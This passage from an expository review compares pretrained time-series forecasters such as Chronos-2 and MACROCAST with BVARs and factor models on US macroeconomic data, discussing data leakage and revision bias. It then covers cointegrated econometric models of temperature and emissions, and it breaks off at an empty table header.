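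The model does not impose a unit root or a long-run relation. After rescaling, a series that rises from 100 to 158 looks like any other steady rise, and the model will probably continue it if similar series in the training data kept rising. The first version of Chronos sorted the rescaled values into a fixed set of intervals, so it could not forecast beyond the outermost ones.

Pretraining helps only if the new series behaves like those in the training data, and Carriero and colleagues note that economic series are a small part of most training collections. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the target data, may not solve this. In one study they cite, fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made most of its forecasts worse, apparently through overfitting. Their model, MACROCAST, has only one million coefficients. They fine-tune it on artificial series generated by BVARs,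 dynamic factor models and univariate models fitted to real data, so part of its training comes from the econometric models it is an alternative to.

### Why the levels matter

Differencing solves the problem trees have with trends, but it discards the gap between series that a VECM uses. Rescaling each series separately can also discard this gap. An example is a network that sees only the last two periods of the earlier pair of series, in which the first falls by 20 per cent of the gap each period and the second rises by 10 per cent of it.

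| | First series | Second series | Changes | Values minus own mean | Expected next changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 109, 110 | 99, 100 | 1 and 1 | −0.5, 0.5 for both | −2 and 1 |
| Case B | 99, 100 | 99, 100 | 1 and 1 | −0.5, 0.5 for both | 0 and 0 |

The differenced inputs are the same in both cases, and so are the demeaned ones, so any network, however flexible, gives the same forecast for both. Converting the forecasts back to the original units does not help, because the network made them without information about the gap.

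A longer history reduces the loss from rescaling. If it covers many periods with both high and low gaps, the averages of the two series differ by about the normal gap, and the demeaned values show whether today's gap is unusual.

Chen and Wang point out that a flexible model can still learn error correction if its inputs include the levels. A network that predicts the change in the first series needs only a weight of −0.2 on that series and 0.2 on the other. It could also learn that adjustment starts only when the gap exceeds 5, which a linear VECM cannot represent. However, it may not find either pattern in a short sample.

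A tree splits on the level of one series at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate the gap between two levels. If the series trend, their levels will also move outside the range of the training data. The forecaster can avoid both problems by predicting changes and including the gap as an input. The gap is stationary, so its future values should mostly stay within the training range. This model is a VECM with a flexible function in place of the linear one, and it requires the same evidence of a long-run relation.

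### Tuning on time-ordered data

The forecaster has to choose the penalty, the tree depth and the number of hidden units. The usual method outside time series is cross-validation, which splits the rows at random into several parts, predicts each part from the others, and picks the settings with the lowest error. With a time series, this can mean predicting March from February and April.

Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023) explain in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* that ordinary cross-validation remains valid for an autoregression whose errors are independent over time. It fails if the errors are correlated, for example when the model omits a lag, because the training rows then contain information about the error in the test row. One solution is to leave a gap on each side of the test observation. With 100 observations and a gap of three, the forecaster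 predicts observation 50 from observations 1–46 and 54–100.

This method still trains on later data, so it can help choose settings but cannot show how a model would have performed in real time. It is safer to choose settings on a separate validation period between the training and test data, as Chen and Wang did. The forecaster should also calculate means and standard deviations from the training data alone. In a direct regression, every training target must be known when the forecast is made, so the last usable training row for a twelve-month-ahead forecast made in December 2019 has inputs from December 2018.

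A forecaster who tries enough settings can overfit the validation period. Chen and Wang compared 192 versions of their transformer on a validation period. The version that did best had a 16 per cent lower validation loss than their original transformer but a higher average error in the test period. They averaged the errors differently in the two periods, which may explain part of the reversal. They had also seen the original test results before they began the search, and they warn that the test period was no longer fresh.

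This is harder still with only thirty years of annual data. Holding back ten years leaves twenty to fit the model and gives only ten one-year-ahead forecasts for choosing the settings. A forecaster can set a BVAR's tightness by the marginal likelihood without holding back any years.

### Leakage in pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster's coefficients may already reflect data from the test period, so careful ordering of the test data is not enough to prevent leakage, of which Carriero and colleagues distinguish two kinds.

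The first, temporal contamination, occurs when the training data include the outcomes the model later has to forecast. Training data that run through 2024 may include the collapse and rebound of 2020, in which case a test on 2020 would measure memorization as well as forecasting skill. Removing the target series from the training data may not be enough, because a model trained without US unemployment could still learn the timing of the pandemic from Canadian unemployment. Training on the target's earlier history is legitimate, as Chen and Wang note, because a forecaster at the time would have had it.

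Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, studied the effect of training on data from after the forecast date, using five sets of pretrained financial forecasters. Each set contained models trained separately on data up to successive years, and all the models received the same history when forecasting. Among the models trained on US data, those whose training data extended past the forecast date gave materially different forecasts from those whose data did not.

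The second kind of leakage, revision bias, occurs when a model learns from revised figures that did not exist on the forecast date. Carriero and colleagues cite evidence that revisions to annualized US GDP growth average more than one percentage point in absolute value. They also cite a study in which macroeconomic data predicted bond returns much less well when the researchers used the figures available at the time. The bias predates pretrained models, and *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) credits Tom Stark and Dean Croushore with showing in 2002 that forecast errors can look deceptively low on revised data. A researcher can re-estimate a VAR on the right data vintage in seconds, but retraining a large pretrained model for every vintage is too expensive.

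The simplest protection against temporal contamination is to test a model only on outcomes published after its training data end. For a recent model and quarterly data, that may leave only a few observations. Developers' statements about what they excluded are useful, but Chen and Wang caution that these statements are not an independent audit.

MACROCAST avoids both kinds of leakage by design. Its first training stage uses about ten million artificial series and no real data. For each forecast date, a nine-minute fine-tuning stage then uses artificial series from models fitted only to the data vintage available at the time. Its designers still know how the past turned out, as does anyone who tests a model on historical data.

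Even with the right vintage, a model may lack information about which figures are likely to change. The latest figure for output growth may be a first estimate, while one from three years earlier has been revised several times. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) considers how a pretrained model could use the revision history as an input and forecast a specified release, such as the first estimate or a later one. A test also has to specify which release counts as the outcome, because a model can predict the first estimate well and the final figure badly.

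## Accuracy on monthly and quarterly macroeconomic data

MACROCAST never trains on later outcomes or revised figures, so Carriero and colleagues could compare it with econometric models in real time without leakage. They forecast 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, using FRED-MD, a database maintained by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. On each of about 300 forecast dates, every model received only the data vintage available at the time. They scored the forecasts against the figures on record about six months after each target month, and excluded forecasts for January to June 2020.

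The BVAR in this test included every available series with six lags, and its tightness came from the marginal likelihood. The factor model, which Carriero and colleagues call a DFM, regresses each series on its own past and on up to eight principal components. They also included two pretrained forecasters from technology companies, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Salesforce's much smaller Moirai 2. These are the median RMSE ratios across the 123 series, with an AR(1) as the benchmark:

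| Horizon | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current month | 1.007 | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| 1 month ahead | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.971 |
| 3 months | 1.017 | 1.004 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| 6 months | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.002 | 0.992 |
| 9 months | 1.019 | 1.004 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.995 |
| 12 months | 1.029 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 1.003 | 0.995 |

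The differences are small. From six months onwards, no model improved on the AR(1) by even 1 per cent for the typical series. This is partly because Carriero and colleagues transformed the series to make them stationary, so a twelve-month-ahead forecast of employment is a forecast of its growth in that single month. Little of that growth is predictable a year ahead, and every sensible forecast is close to the mean. Errors in forecasting the level of employment would accumulate over all twelve months, so the same test on levels could show larger differences between the models.

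MACROCAST's gains were small but widespread. It had a lower RMSE than the AR(1) for 86 per cent of the series one month ahead and about 75 per cent twelve months ahead, while the BVAR's share fell from 53 to 17 per cent. At twelve months, the econometric models had RMSE ratios above 1.10 for roughly a quarter of the series. Most of the gains on individual series could be due to chance. At the 10 per cent level, MACROCAST was significantly more accurate than the AR(1) for more than half of the series one month ahead, but no model did so at three months or beyond.

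MACROCAST's win over the BVAR and the factor model is a little surprising, since much of its training data came from models of these kinds. Training on artificial series from several models may make it behave like an average of them, and averaged forecasts often beat the individual ones. But MACROCAST's designers also ran the test, and they chose fairly basic econometric models. The BVAR had no stochastic volatility. The factor model did not use the Kalman filter, and when a series was a month late, Carriero and colleagues repeated its last value. The current-month figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a central bank's DFM would nowcast.

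### Headline series and the federal funds rate

The medians combine series on which the models performed very differently. The next table gives the RMSE ratios for four closely watched series.

| Series and horizon | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.807 | 0.747 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 1.009 | 0.900 |
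| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.962 | 0.967 | 1.011 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.040 | 1.023 | 1.017 | 1.050 | 1.002 |
| Unemployment, 1 month | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.036 | 1.001 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 1.557 | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 1.126 | 1.038 | 1.009 | 1.099 | 0.989 |

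The BVAR did well at the shortest horizons. For the current month, it had the lowest RMSE of all five models for industrial production (a ratio of 0.919), unemployment (0.834) and capacity utilisation in manufacturing (0.885). By six months ahead, it was less accurate than the AR(1) for all three. There is therefore no clear reason to replace a BVAR with a pretrained model when forecasting this month's unemployment rate. For employment, however, MACROCAST had a large advantage that lasted the whole year.

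Both linear models forecast the federal funds rate poorly, with one-month-ahead RMSEs more than 50 per cent higher than the AR(1)'s. Earlier studies had found that BVARs forecast this rate reasonably well. Carriero and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of monthly changes in the rate in the BVAR. That can't be the whole explanation, since the AR(1) also used monthly changes.

The pandemic is another likely cause. The scoring leaves out forecasts for the first half of 2020, but Carriero and colleagues describe no adjustment for those months in the estimation, and forecasts for July 2020 onwards count in full. The AR(1) for the funds rate uses only past changes in the rate, which soon returned to almost zero. The BVAR and the factor model also respond to employment and output, which were still changing sharply. Suppose a model predicts a rise of 0.05 points in the funds rate for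 each 1 per cent of employment growth. If employment grows by 3 per cent in a month, the model predicts a rise of 0.15 points, even though the central bank is holding the rate near zero. A few errors like this can dominate the RMSE of a series that hardly moves for years.

An earlier comparison by the same economists is consistent with this explanation. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) used the same kind of BVAR on 120 US series, with a test period ending in 2019. The BVAR's worst ratio for any series one month ahead was 1.158. The two tests also used different data vintages, so the comparison does not isolate the pandemic's effect, but it does show that a ratio of 1.557 is not typical of BVARs.

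### Cointegration was not part of the test

The real-time test included no VECM, and its data transformations removed most of the information that a VECM would use. Carriero and colleagues used growth rates of output and employment, and changes in interest rates and inflation. As a result, none of the models, including the pretrained ones, could use gaps between the levels of variables, such as consumption and income.

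Interest rates are a partial exception. The dataset contains seven spreads between other interest rates and the federal funds rate, all in levels. If two interest rates are cointegrated with weights of 1 and −1, their spread is the gap that a VECM would include. The BVAR included these spreads but still forecast the funds rate poorly. This is weak evidence against error correction, because the BVAR also had to estimate coefficients on more than a hundred other series.

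Housing starts and building permits also entered in log levels, and the pretrained forecasters had their largest gains on these series. Twelve months ahead, the median ratio for the ten housing series was 0.762 for Chronos-2 and 0.792 for Moirai 2, compared with 1.034 for the BVAR and 1.023 for the factor model. These series have long cycles, and an AR(1) misses their turning points because it always predicts a steady return to the mean. For labour-market series one month ahead, the factor model (0.945) was nearly as accurate as Chronos-2 (0.935).

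### Small networks, trees and older pretrained models

The older comparison covers more kinds of machine learning. Carriero and colleagues first estimated the econometric models on data for 1960–1984, then forecast January 1985 to December 2019 with an expanding window, using revised data throughout. The factor model had a single factor. The small neural network used only the last twelve values of the series it was forecasting. The tree model, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), summed 250 small trees that could split on any of the other series.

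| Model | Median ratio, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.023 | 1.420 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 1.101 |
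| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 1.068 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.482 |

TimesFM is Google's pretrained forecaster. Three other pretrained forecasters in the study did worse than most of the models in the table. One of them, Lag-Llama, had an RMSE more than seven times the AR(1)'s on its worst series. A forecaster would spot and discard such predictions, but someone forecasting hundreds of series automatically might not.

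The median ratio fell at every horizon between the first and second versions of Chronos and Moirai. The first version of Chronos was about as accurate as the factor model one month ahead, and Chronos-2 was about 2 per cent better. The gain is modest, but it already makes conclusions from 2024 about pretrained forecasters partly out of date.

Flexible learners trained only on the macroeconomic data were no more accurate than the linear models. The neural network and BART did worst on series close to a unit root. For several of these series, the network's RMSE one month ahead was more than 1.5 times the AR(1)'s. For interest and exchange rates, the two methods' median ratios to the AR(1)'s RMSE ranged from 1.09 to 1.22 across the horizons. This is expected because trees cannot forecast outside the range of their training targets and networks extrapolate unreliably. One month ahead, the BVAR,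 the factor model and the first version of Chronos were about equally accurate at all levels of persistence.

The network had the lowest median ratio of any model, 0.905, for labour-market series one month ahead. Nonlinearity can therefore help with some series, but using one small network for all 120 would have improved forecasts by almost nothing on average.

The factor model and the BVAR did slightly better in this test than in the real-time one. For example, the BVAR's median twelve months ahead was 0.999, compared with 1.029 in the real-time test. Revised data and a test period without the pandemic may have helped. Using one factor instead of as many as eight may also have helped the factor model, as Chernis and colleagues found that fewer factors forecast better.

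### How much leakage could explain

The pretrained forecasters had an advantage in the 1985–2019 test because their training data ran well past most of the forecast dates. For several of them, including the first version of Moirai, the listed training data include a large part of FRED-MD. To see how much this might help, Carriero and colleagues gave the BVAR and the factor model the same advantage by estimating them on all the data through 2022. Both then beat the AR(1) for most series and horizons, and were clearly more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM.

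This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of leakage in pretrained models. With 120 series and six lags, each equation of the BVAR has 721 coefficients, estimated from only 756 months of data, from 1960 to 2022. Even after shrinkage, a model this large can closely fit a test period included in its estimation sample. A pretrained forecaster uses the same coefficients for every series in its training data, so it has less room to memorise any one of them. Still, the experiment shows that including the test period in estimation can improve accuracy by more than the whole difference between the models in the table.

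The housing forecasts give the most reason to suspect that the training data included the outcomes being forecast. Twelve months ahead, TimesFM had a median ratio of 0.555 for the housing series, mainly because it predicted the collapse of 2007–2009. Housing starts had been falling since early 2006, so TimesFM may simply have continued the decline. But many series in its training data could also have covered the crisis, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. In the real-time test, MACROCAST, which can't have had advance information about the collapse, improved on the AR(1) for housing by 8 per cent twelve months ahead, compared with 24 per cent for Chronos-2. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the larger models' broader training data could account for part of this difference.

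Leakage is an even greater concern with text models. Carriero and colleagues cite a study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici in which a large language model forecast inflation more accurately than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. A text model's training data may include news reports of the inflation figures it is used to predict, and instructing the model to ignore them does not guarantee that it will.

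### Shrinkage or nonlinearity

Varying one feature of a model at a time can show more clearly where gains in accuracy come from. Chi and colleagues forecast the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 predictors, using linear regressions and neural networks with one or two small hidden layers. They chose the settings using forecasts for 1980–1999 and tested the models from 2000 onwards. They forecast several percentiles of the outcome instead of only its average, because policymakers often care most about the risk of a sharp rise.

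Chi and colleagues scored each percentile forecast with a loss that weights errors above and below the forecast according to the percentile. For the 95th percentile, an outcome above the forecast counts 19 times as much as one the same distance below it. For the median, the loss is proportional to the absolute error. The table, calculated from their reported losses, compares each model's test-period loss with that of a constant forecast based on past percentiles. "Strong shrinkage" means that the penalty reduced the variance of the fitted forecasts to about 20 per cent of its unpenalised value.

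| Forecast | Linear, strong shrinkage | Network, strong shrinkage | Linear, no shrinkage | Network, no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| Median | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 95th percentile | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

Without shrinkage, both the linear and nonlinear models did worse than a constant. With strong shrinkage, both did better and there was almost no difference between them. The predictors were most useful for the 95th percentile, where the loss fell by more than a quarter. For the median, the improvement was small and within the range of chance. A forecaster who looks only at the central forecast would therefore miss most of the benefit of the large dataset. Chi and colleagues also found that linear and nonlinear forecasts were nearly identical for unemployment one year ahead and industrial production one month ahead.

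Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanovic and Surprenant reached a very different conclusion about nonlinearity in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2022). They forecast industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and the spread between long and short interest rates up to two years ahead, with a test period from 1980 to 2017. Nonlinear methods, including random forests and kernel regressions, brought the largest gains, mostly at times of high uncertainty, financial stress or falling house prices. They also found that a standard factor model was the best way to regularize models that use a large dataset, which fits Chi and colleagues' emphasis on shrinkage.

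Neither the forecast horizon nor the test period is likely to explain the disagreement on its own. Chi and colleagues also found no benefit from nonlinearity at one year, and their networks also failed to beat linear models in 1980–1999. The choice of targets and methods seems more important. Housing starts and interest-rate spreads have long swings and may respond to financial stress in ways that monthly changes in unemployment do not. Chi and colleagues' networks also had at most eight units per layer, and they predict differently from forests and kernels. Results may therefore not carry over from unemployment to housing, or from one flexible learner to another.

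Small samples make flexible models harder to justify. In Chen and Wang's three-variable test, a lasso that forecast each horizon directly had a lower average error than two small transformers. The pandemic and the inflation that followed dominated the test period, so the result is weak evidence about calmer years. Still, a linear model with a good penalty takes little computation to fit, and a new neural network should at least be more accurate than that.

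### Calm periods and crises

Averages over twenty or thirty years can hide when a model is more accurate. Carriero and colleagues compared MACROCAST's accuracy with the AR(1)'s over successive twelve-month windows for five series. MACROCAST's largest gains came around the 2001 recession and especially in 2008–2009, when it was much more accurate for employment, unemployment and the federal funds rate. In the calm expansions of the mid-2000s and 2016–2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat and sometimes more accurate.

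MACROCAST's accuracy on the federal funds rate varied with the type of episode. It did well when the central bank cut rates rapidly in 2008 and 2009. In 2022 and 2023, when the central bank raised rates at meeting after meeting, an AR(1) that predicted the latest change would continue did better. MACROCAST's good average for this series therefore depends heavily on the 2008–2009 crisis.

Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (May 2026), whom Carriero and colleagues cite, compared Chronos-2 with BVARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. In the older comparison by Carriero and colleagues, pretrained forecasters also did relatively better in 2020–2022 than before the pandemic, but their training data included the pandemic. Leakage should help most in crises, which are hard to predict but easy to recognise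 in hindsight. An advantage in past crises is therefore weaker evidence than an equally large one in calm years. MACROCAST's record in 2008–2009 is more convincing because it had no access to later data.

Linear models also forecast inflation poorly after 2020. *BISTRO* describes a transformer that the Bank for International Settlements fine-tuned on its own large collection of macroeconomic data. The model correctly predicted that the 2021 rise in inflation would persist, while standard benchmarks predicted a return to the mean. A stationary model predicts such a return unless something else in the data indicates otherwise. If inflation had fallen quickly, as many economists expected at the time, the same benchmarks would have forecast it well. One episode is not enough to show that the transformer can distinguish lasting surges from brief ones.

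Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to forecast the components of the German consumer price index for 2021–2025. When the model was given one series at a time, it was about as accurate as automatic versions of standard univariate methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Its accuracy improved considerably when it was given the components together, which suggests that related series can help during such a period. The univariate methods could not use the other components, so a BVAR or a factor model would be a fairer comparison.

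The evidence from quarterly data is different. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found that pretrained forecasters could match or beat classical models of New Zealand's GDP growth without fine-tuning, but became less accurate during rapid shocks. This need not contradict the results for US crises. A lockdown can cut output within weeks, with no sign of it in earlier data. The 2008 crisis unfolded over many months, so a model could use the first bad figures to adjust its later forecasts. The real-time test of MACROCAST also excluded the first half of 2020, the most abrupt shock in its sample. Pretrained models may therefore adapt faster than a BVAR once a recession is under way, but be no better at predicting its start.

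### Fine-tuning and combining forecasts

Training pretrained models further on macroeconomic data (fine-tuning) has given disappointing results so far. Fine-tuning made most of Chronos-2's forecasts worse in Guerron-Quintana and colleagues' study, and Carriero and colleagues found only marginal gains when they fine-tuned TimesFM and the first version of Moirai on FRED-MD. MACROCAST gets around the shortage of macroeconomic data by fine-tuning on thousands of artificial panels, but this has so far worked in only one study, for one small model.

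Combining the two kinds of model is simpler. Carriero and colleagues fitted a BVAR, used a pretrained model to forecast the BVAR's residuals, and added the two forecasts. If the BVAR forecasts growth of 0.2 per cent, and the pretrained model forecasts that the BVAR's recent underprediction of 0.1 points will continue, the combined forecast is 0.3 per cent. This resembles intercept correction, except that the pretrained model determines how much of the recent error carries over.

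| Model | Median ratio, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| BVAR plus Moirai | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1.139 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| BVAR plus TimesFM | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 1.150 |

The combinations mainly protected against very bad forecasts. One month ahead, the worst ratio fell from 1.436 for Moirai alone to 1.139 for the combination. The combinations also had slightly lower medians than either component at one and three months, but made no practical difference at twelve months.

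Carriero and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing which series each model forecast well. One month ahead, the correlation between the BVAR's and TimesFM's ratios across the 120 series was only 0.07, so the two models did well on different series. By six months, the correlation was 0.59. This is only indirect evidence for their explanation, because two models with similar RMSEs for a series can still make their errors in different months, and combining them would then help. The correlation between the models' forecast errors would be better evidence.

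One month ahead, the simpler one-factor model, which has no pretrained component, had a median of 0.965, lower than that of either combination. The newer Chronos-2, used alone, had lower medians than both combinations at one, three and twelve months, although leakage may have improved both its results and theirs.

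## Emissions and temperature forecasts from econometric models

Most temperature and emissions series are annual, so forecasters have far fewer observations than in the monthly comparisons above. But temperature forecasters have an advantage over economists because physics explains why some of their series should stay together in the long run, so they don't have to rely on a rank test alone.

### The climate as a cointegrated system

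An energy-balance model tracks the heat that the Earth gains and loses. Its main input is radiative forcing, the effect of greenhouse gases, aerosols, the sun and volcanoes on the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The two-component version separates the surface, which warms quickly, from the deep ocean, which warms slowly. With $F$ for forcing and $T_m$ and $T_d$ for the temperatures of the surface and the deep ocean, the yearly changes are approximately

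$$\Delta T_{m,t} = \frac{1}{C_m}\,(F_{t-1} - \lambda T_{m,t-1}) - \frac{\gamma}{C_m}\,(T_{m,t-1} - T_{d,t-1}), \qquad \Delta T_{d,t} = \frac{\gamma}{C_d}\,(T_{m,t-1} - T_{d,t-1})$$

The surface loses $\lambda$ watts to space for each degree of warming, $\gamma$ sets how fast heat flows into the deep ocean, and $C_m$ and $C_d$ are heat capacities.

These equations already have the form of a VECM. Each bracket is a gap between levels, and the coefficients in front are adjustment speeds. Pretis (2020), in *Econometric modelling of climate systems*, showed that the two-component model is equivalent to a cointegrated VAR. If forcing has a unit root, it passes the root on to the surface and then to the deep ocean. The three series $(F, T_m, T_d)$ then share one random walk and have two long-run relations:

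$$\beta' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result provided a physical justification for using cointegration in climate research, which critics had said was lacking. It also lets researchers test an energy-balance model with the econometric methods described earlier.

A made-up example shows how slowly the second gap closes. Suppose forcing rises permanently by 3.7, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, with $\lambda = 1.4$, $\gamma = 0.7$, $C_m = 8$ and $C_d = 100$.

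| Years after the rise | Surface warming (°C) | Deep-ocean warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 0.95 |
| Long run | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The surface completes almost two thirds of its warming in ten years, but the rest takes centuries. In a model without the deep ocean, the 2.07 degrees reached after a century could look like the final response. Pretis found that earlier statistical estimates of the response to carbon dioxide may be too low because the models were misspecified. His own estimates became very uncertain once he allowed for breaks from volcanic eruptions. An earlier version of the work, *Econometric models of climate systems* (2015), included ocean heat only down to 700 metres.

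Bruns, Csereklyei and Stern (2020), in *A Multicointegration Model of Global Climate Change*, included heat storage in their model without needing a long record of ocean measurements. Each year's gap between forcing and the heat lost to space is heat that the Earth has stored, so the sum of past gaps measures its total heat content. They found that this sum cointegrates with surface temperature. Their approach requires the more complicated methods for I(2) series.

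### The dispute over I(1) and I(2)

In an energy-balance model, temperature should have the same order of integration as forcing. Beenstock, Reingewertz and Paldor (2012), in *Polynomial cointegration tests of anthropogenic impact on global warming*, argued that the data contradict this. They applied several unit-root tests to annual data from 1850 or 1880 to 2007. The ADF statistic was −0.46 for the yearly change in carbon dioxide forcing, far from rejecting a unit root, and −8.23 for the yearly change in temperature, which rejects one. They concluded that greenhouse-gas forcing is I(2), while temperature and solar radiation are I(1).

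An I(2) series cannot cointegrate directly with an I(1) series, because the gap between them would still be I(2). Several I(2) series can, however, combine into an I(1) series that then cointegrates with temperature. Beenstock and colleagues tested this possibility in two steps:

1. They regressed carbon dioxide forcing on methane and nitrous oxide forcing. The residual appeared to be I(1), and they called it the "anthropogenic anomaly".
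2. They regressed temperature on this anomaly and solar radiation, and tested the new residual for a unit root.

The ADF statistic in the second step was −2.48, well short of the critical value of −4.56, so the test did not find cointegration. The Phillips-Perron test, a variant of the Dickey-Fuller test, did find it, but the paper gave that result less weight and concluded that the long-run relation between greenhouse gases and temperature was spurious, although the gases might have had a temporary effect.

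Pretis and Hendry (2013), in *Comment on "Polynomial cointegration tests of anthropogenic impact on global warming"*, replied that a change in measurement had made the tests falsely indicate a second unit root. The carbon dioxide data come from ice cores up to 1958 and from direct air samples after that, and the two parts behave very differently. When Pretis and Hendry tested the parts separately, they rejected a unit root in the yearly change in both. The change varied around a constant mean before 1958 and around a rising linear trend afterwards. For nitrous oxide, they could reject a unit root only in the later part, but the ice-core figures for that gas look so artificial that the failure to reject one in the earlier part means little.

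Beenstock and colleagues tested the null hypothesis of a second unit root, allowing for one break at an unknown date. Their statistic was −3.88, against a critical value of −4.27, so they could not reject the null. They took this as a rejection of an I(1) series with a break, but failing to reject a second unit root is weak evidence that it exists.

The second objection from Pretis and Hendry is more damaging because it holds whatever the order of integration. The warming effects of the gases add up, so a test of human influence must use their total. The anomaly is only the part of carbon dioxide forcing that the other gases do not explain, and it leaves out most of the rise they share. A regression that also omits an I(1) variable, such as ocean heat, will tend to have a non-stationary residual even if greenhouse gases warm the planet. The test therefore could not support the conclusion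 Beenstock and colleagues drew from it.

Pretis and Hendry also argue that no series is I(1) or I(2) by nature. Chlorofluorocarbon emissions were zero before the chemicals were invented, grew quickly after the Second World War and fell after the Montreal Protocol, so their order of integration depends on the period. Pretis and Hendry accept that noisy temperature data could hide a unit root present in forcing.

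Others dispute that temperature has a stochastic trend. *Forecasting Climate Change Using a Multivariate Cointegrated System* (Castle, Doornik and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies find a fixed trend with breaks instead. The choice of trend affects forecast ranges, which keep widening for a random walk but not for deviations from a known line. In practice, a fixed trend that can break at any time may be as hard to forecast as a random walk.

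Longer records do not easily settle such questions. *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures* (2023) fits a cointegrated VAR to world output, temperature and forcing since the year 1000, but some of the data are interpolated. Pretis and Hendry warn that interpolation creates measurement errors that usually make a series look less integrated than it is.

### Thirty years of temperature forecasts

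Castle and colleagues extended Pretis's system to six series: greenhouse-gas forcing, aerosol forcing, surface temperature, ocean heat, Arctic sea ice and sea level. They used annual data from 1880 to 2023. The model's external inputs are volcanic forcing, solar forcing and the El Niño cycle, a recurring warming of the Pacific.

The search for breaks used a method called indicator saturation. It added a possible step and a possible change of trend at nearly every date, about 280 candidates in all, and kept only those significant at the 0.1 per cent level. At that threshold, fewer than one false break should survive on average. The method kept two changes of trend, in 1963 and 1992, close to the eruptions of Mount Agung and Mount Pinatubo.

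The rank test clearly supported three long-run relations. For a fourth, the statistic was 80.9, below the 5 per cent critical value of 86.2, but the model includes it because the physical reasoning behind the model implied four. With six series, three lags and 141 observations, the model meets Johansen's rule of thumb for small samples. In the long run, doubling carbon dioxide warms the surface by 2.6 degrees in this model, compared with 2.8 in the model of Bruns and colleagues.

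To test the forecasts, Castle and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients on data through 1993 and forecast 1994–2023. The table shows the RMSE. For each of the two VARs, it gives the lower RMSE from the versions with and without breaks.

| Series | VECM with breaks | VECM without | VAR in levels | VAR in differences | AR(1) | Trend with breaks | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
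| Ocean heat (10²² joules) | 3.92 | 3.30 | 8.41 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 3.86 | 15.3 |
| Sea ice (million km²) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.84 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Sea level (mm) | 6.6 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 10.8 | 55.2 | 23.0 | 59.7 |

The VECM's temperature error was half that of the VAR in differences, a much larger advantage than in most macroeconomic comparisons. Christoffersen and Diebold found that cointegration helps little at long horizons, but their argument relies on growing uncertainty about the common random walk. Here the trend in greenhouse-gas forcing was easy to predict, and even a straight line with breaks forecast it almost as well as the VECM.

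The forcing series comes from climate-model simulations. It is easy to predict partly because Castle and colleagues used a version smoothed over a 20-year window, so the values just before 1994 already contain some information about later years. They also chose the model's equations using data through 2023 and gave the model the actual El Niño and volcanic values for the test years. A forecaster in 1993 could not have expected an error as small as the model's 0.07 degrees over thirty years, which is no larger than its typical one-year temperature error of 0.08 within the sample.

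The rival VARs had these advantages too, so the comparison still favours cointegration. However, it uses a single forecast path, with horizons from one to thirty years. Castle and colleagues report that most of the differences are significant at the 1 per cent level, but their version of the Diebold-Mariano test was not designed for a horizon that lengthens with every observation.

If forcing continues on its current path, the model predicts warming of 3.4 degrees above the 1850–1900 average by 2100. The next table compares its projections under four standard emissions scenarios with the 90 per cent ranges of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

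| Emissions | Warming by 2100 (°C) | IPCC range | Sea-level rise by 2100 (m) | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
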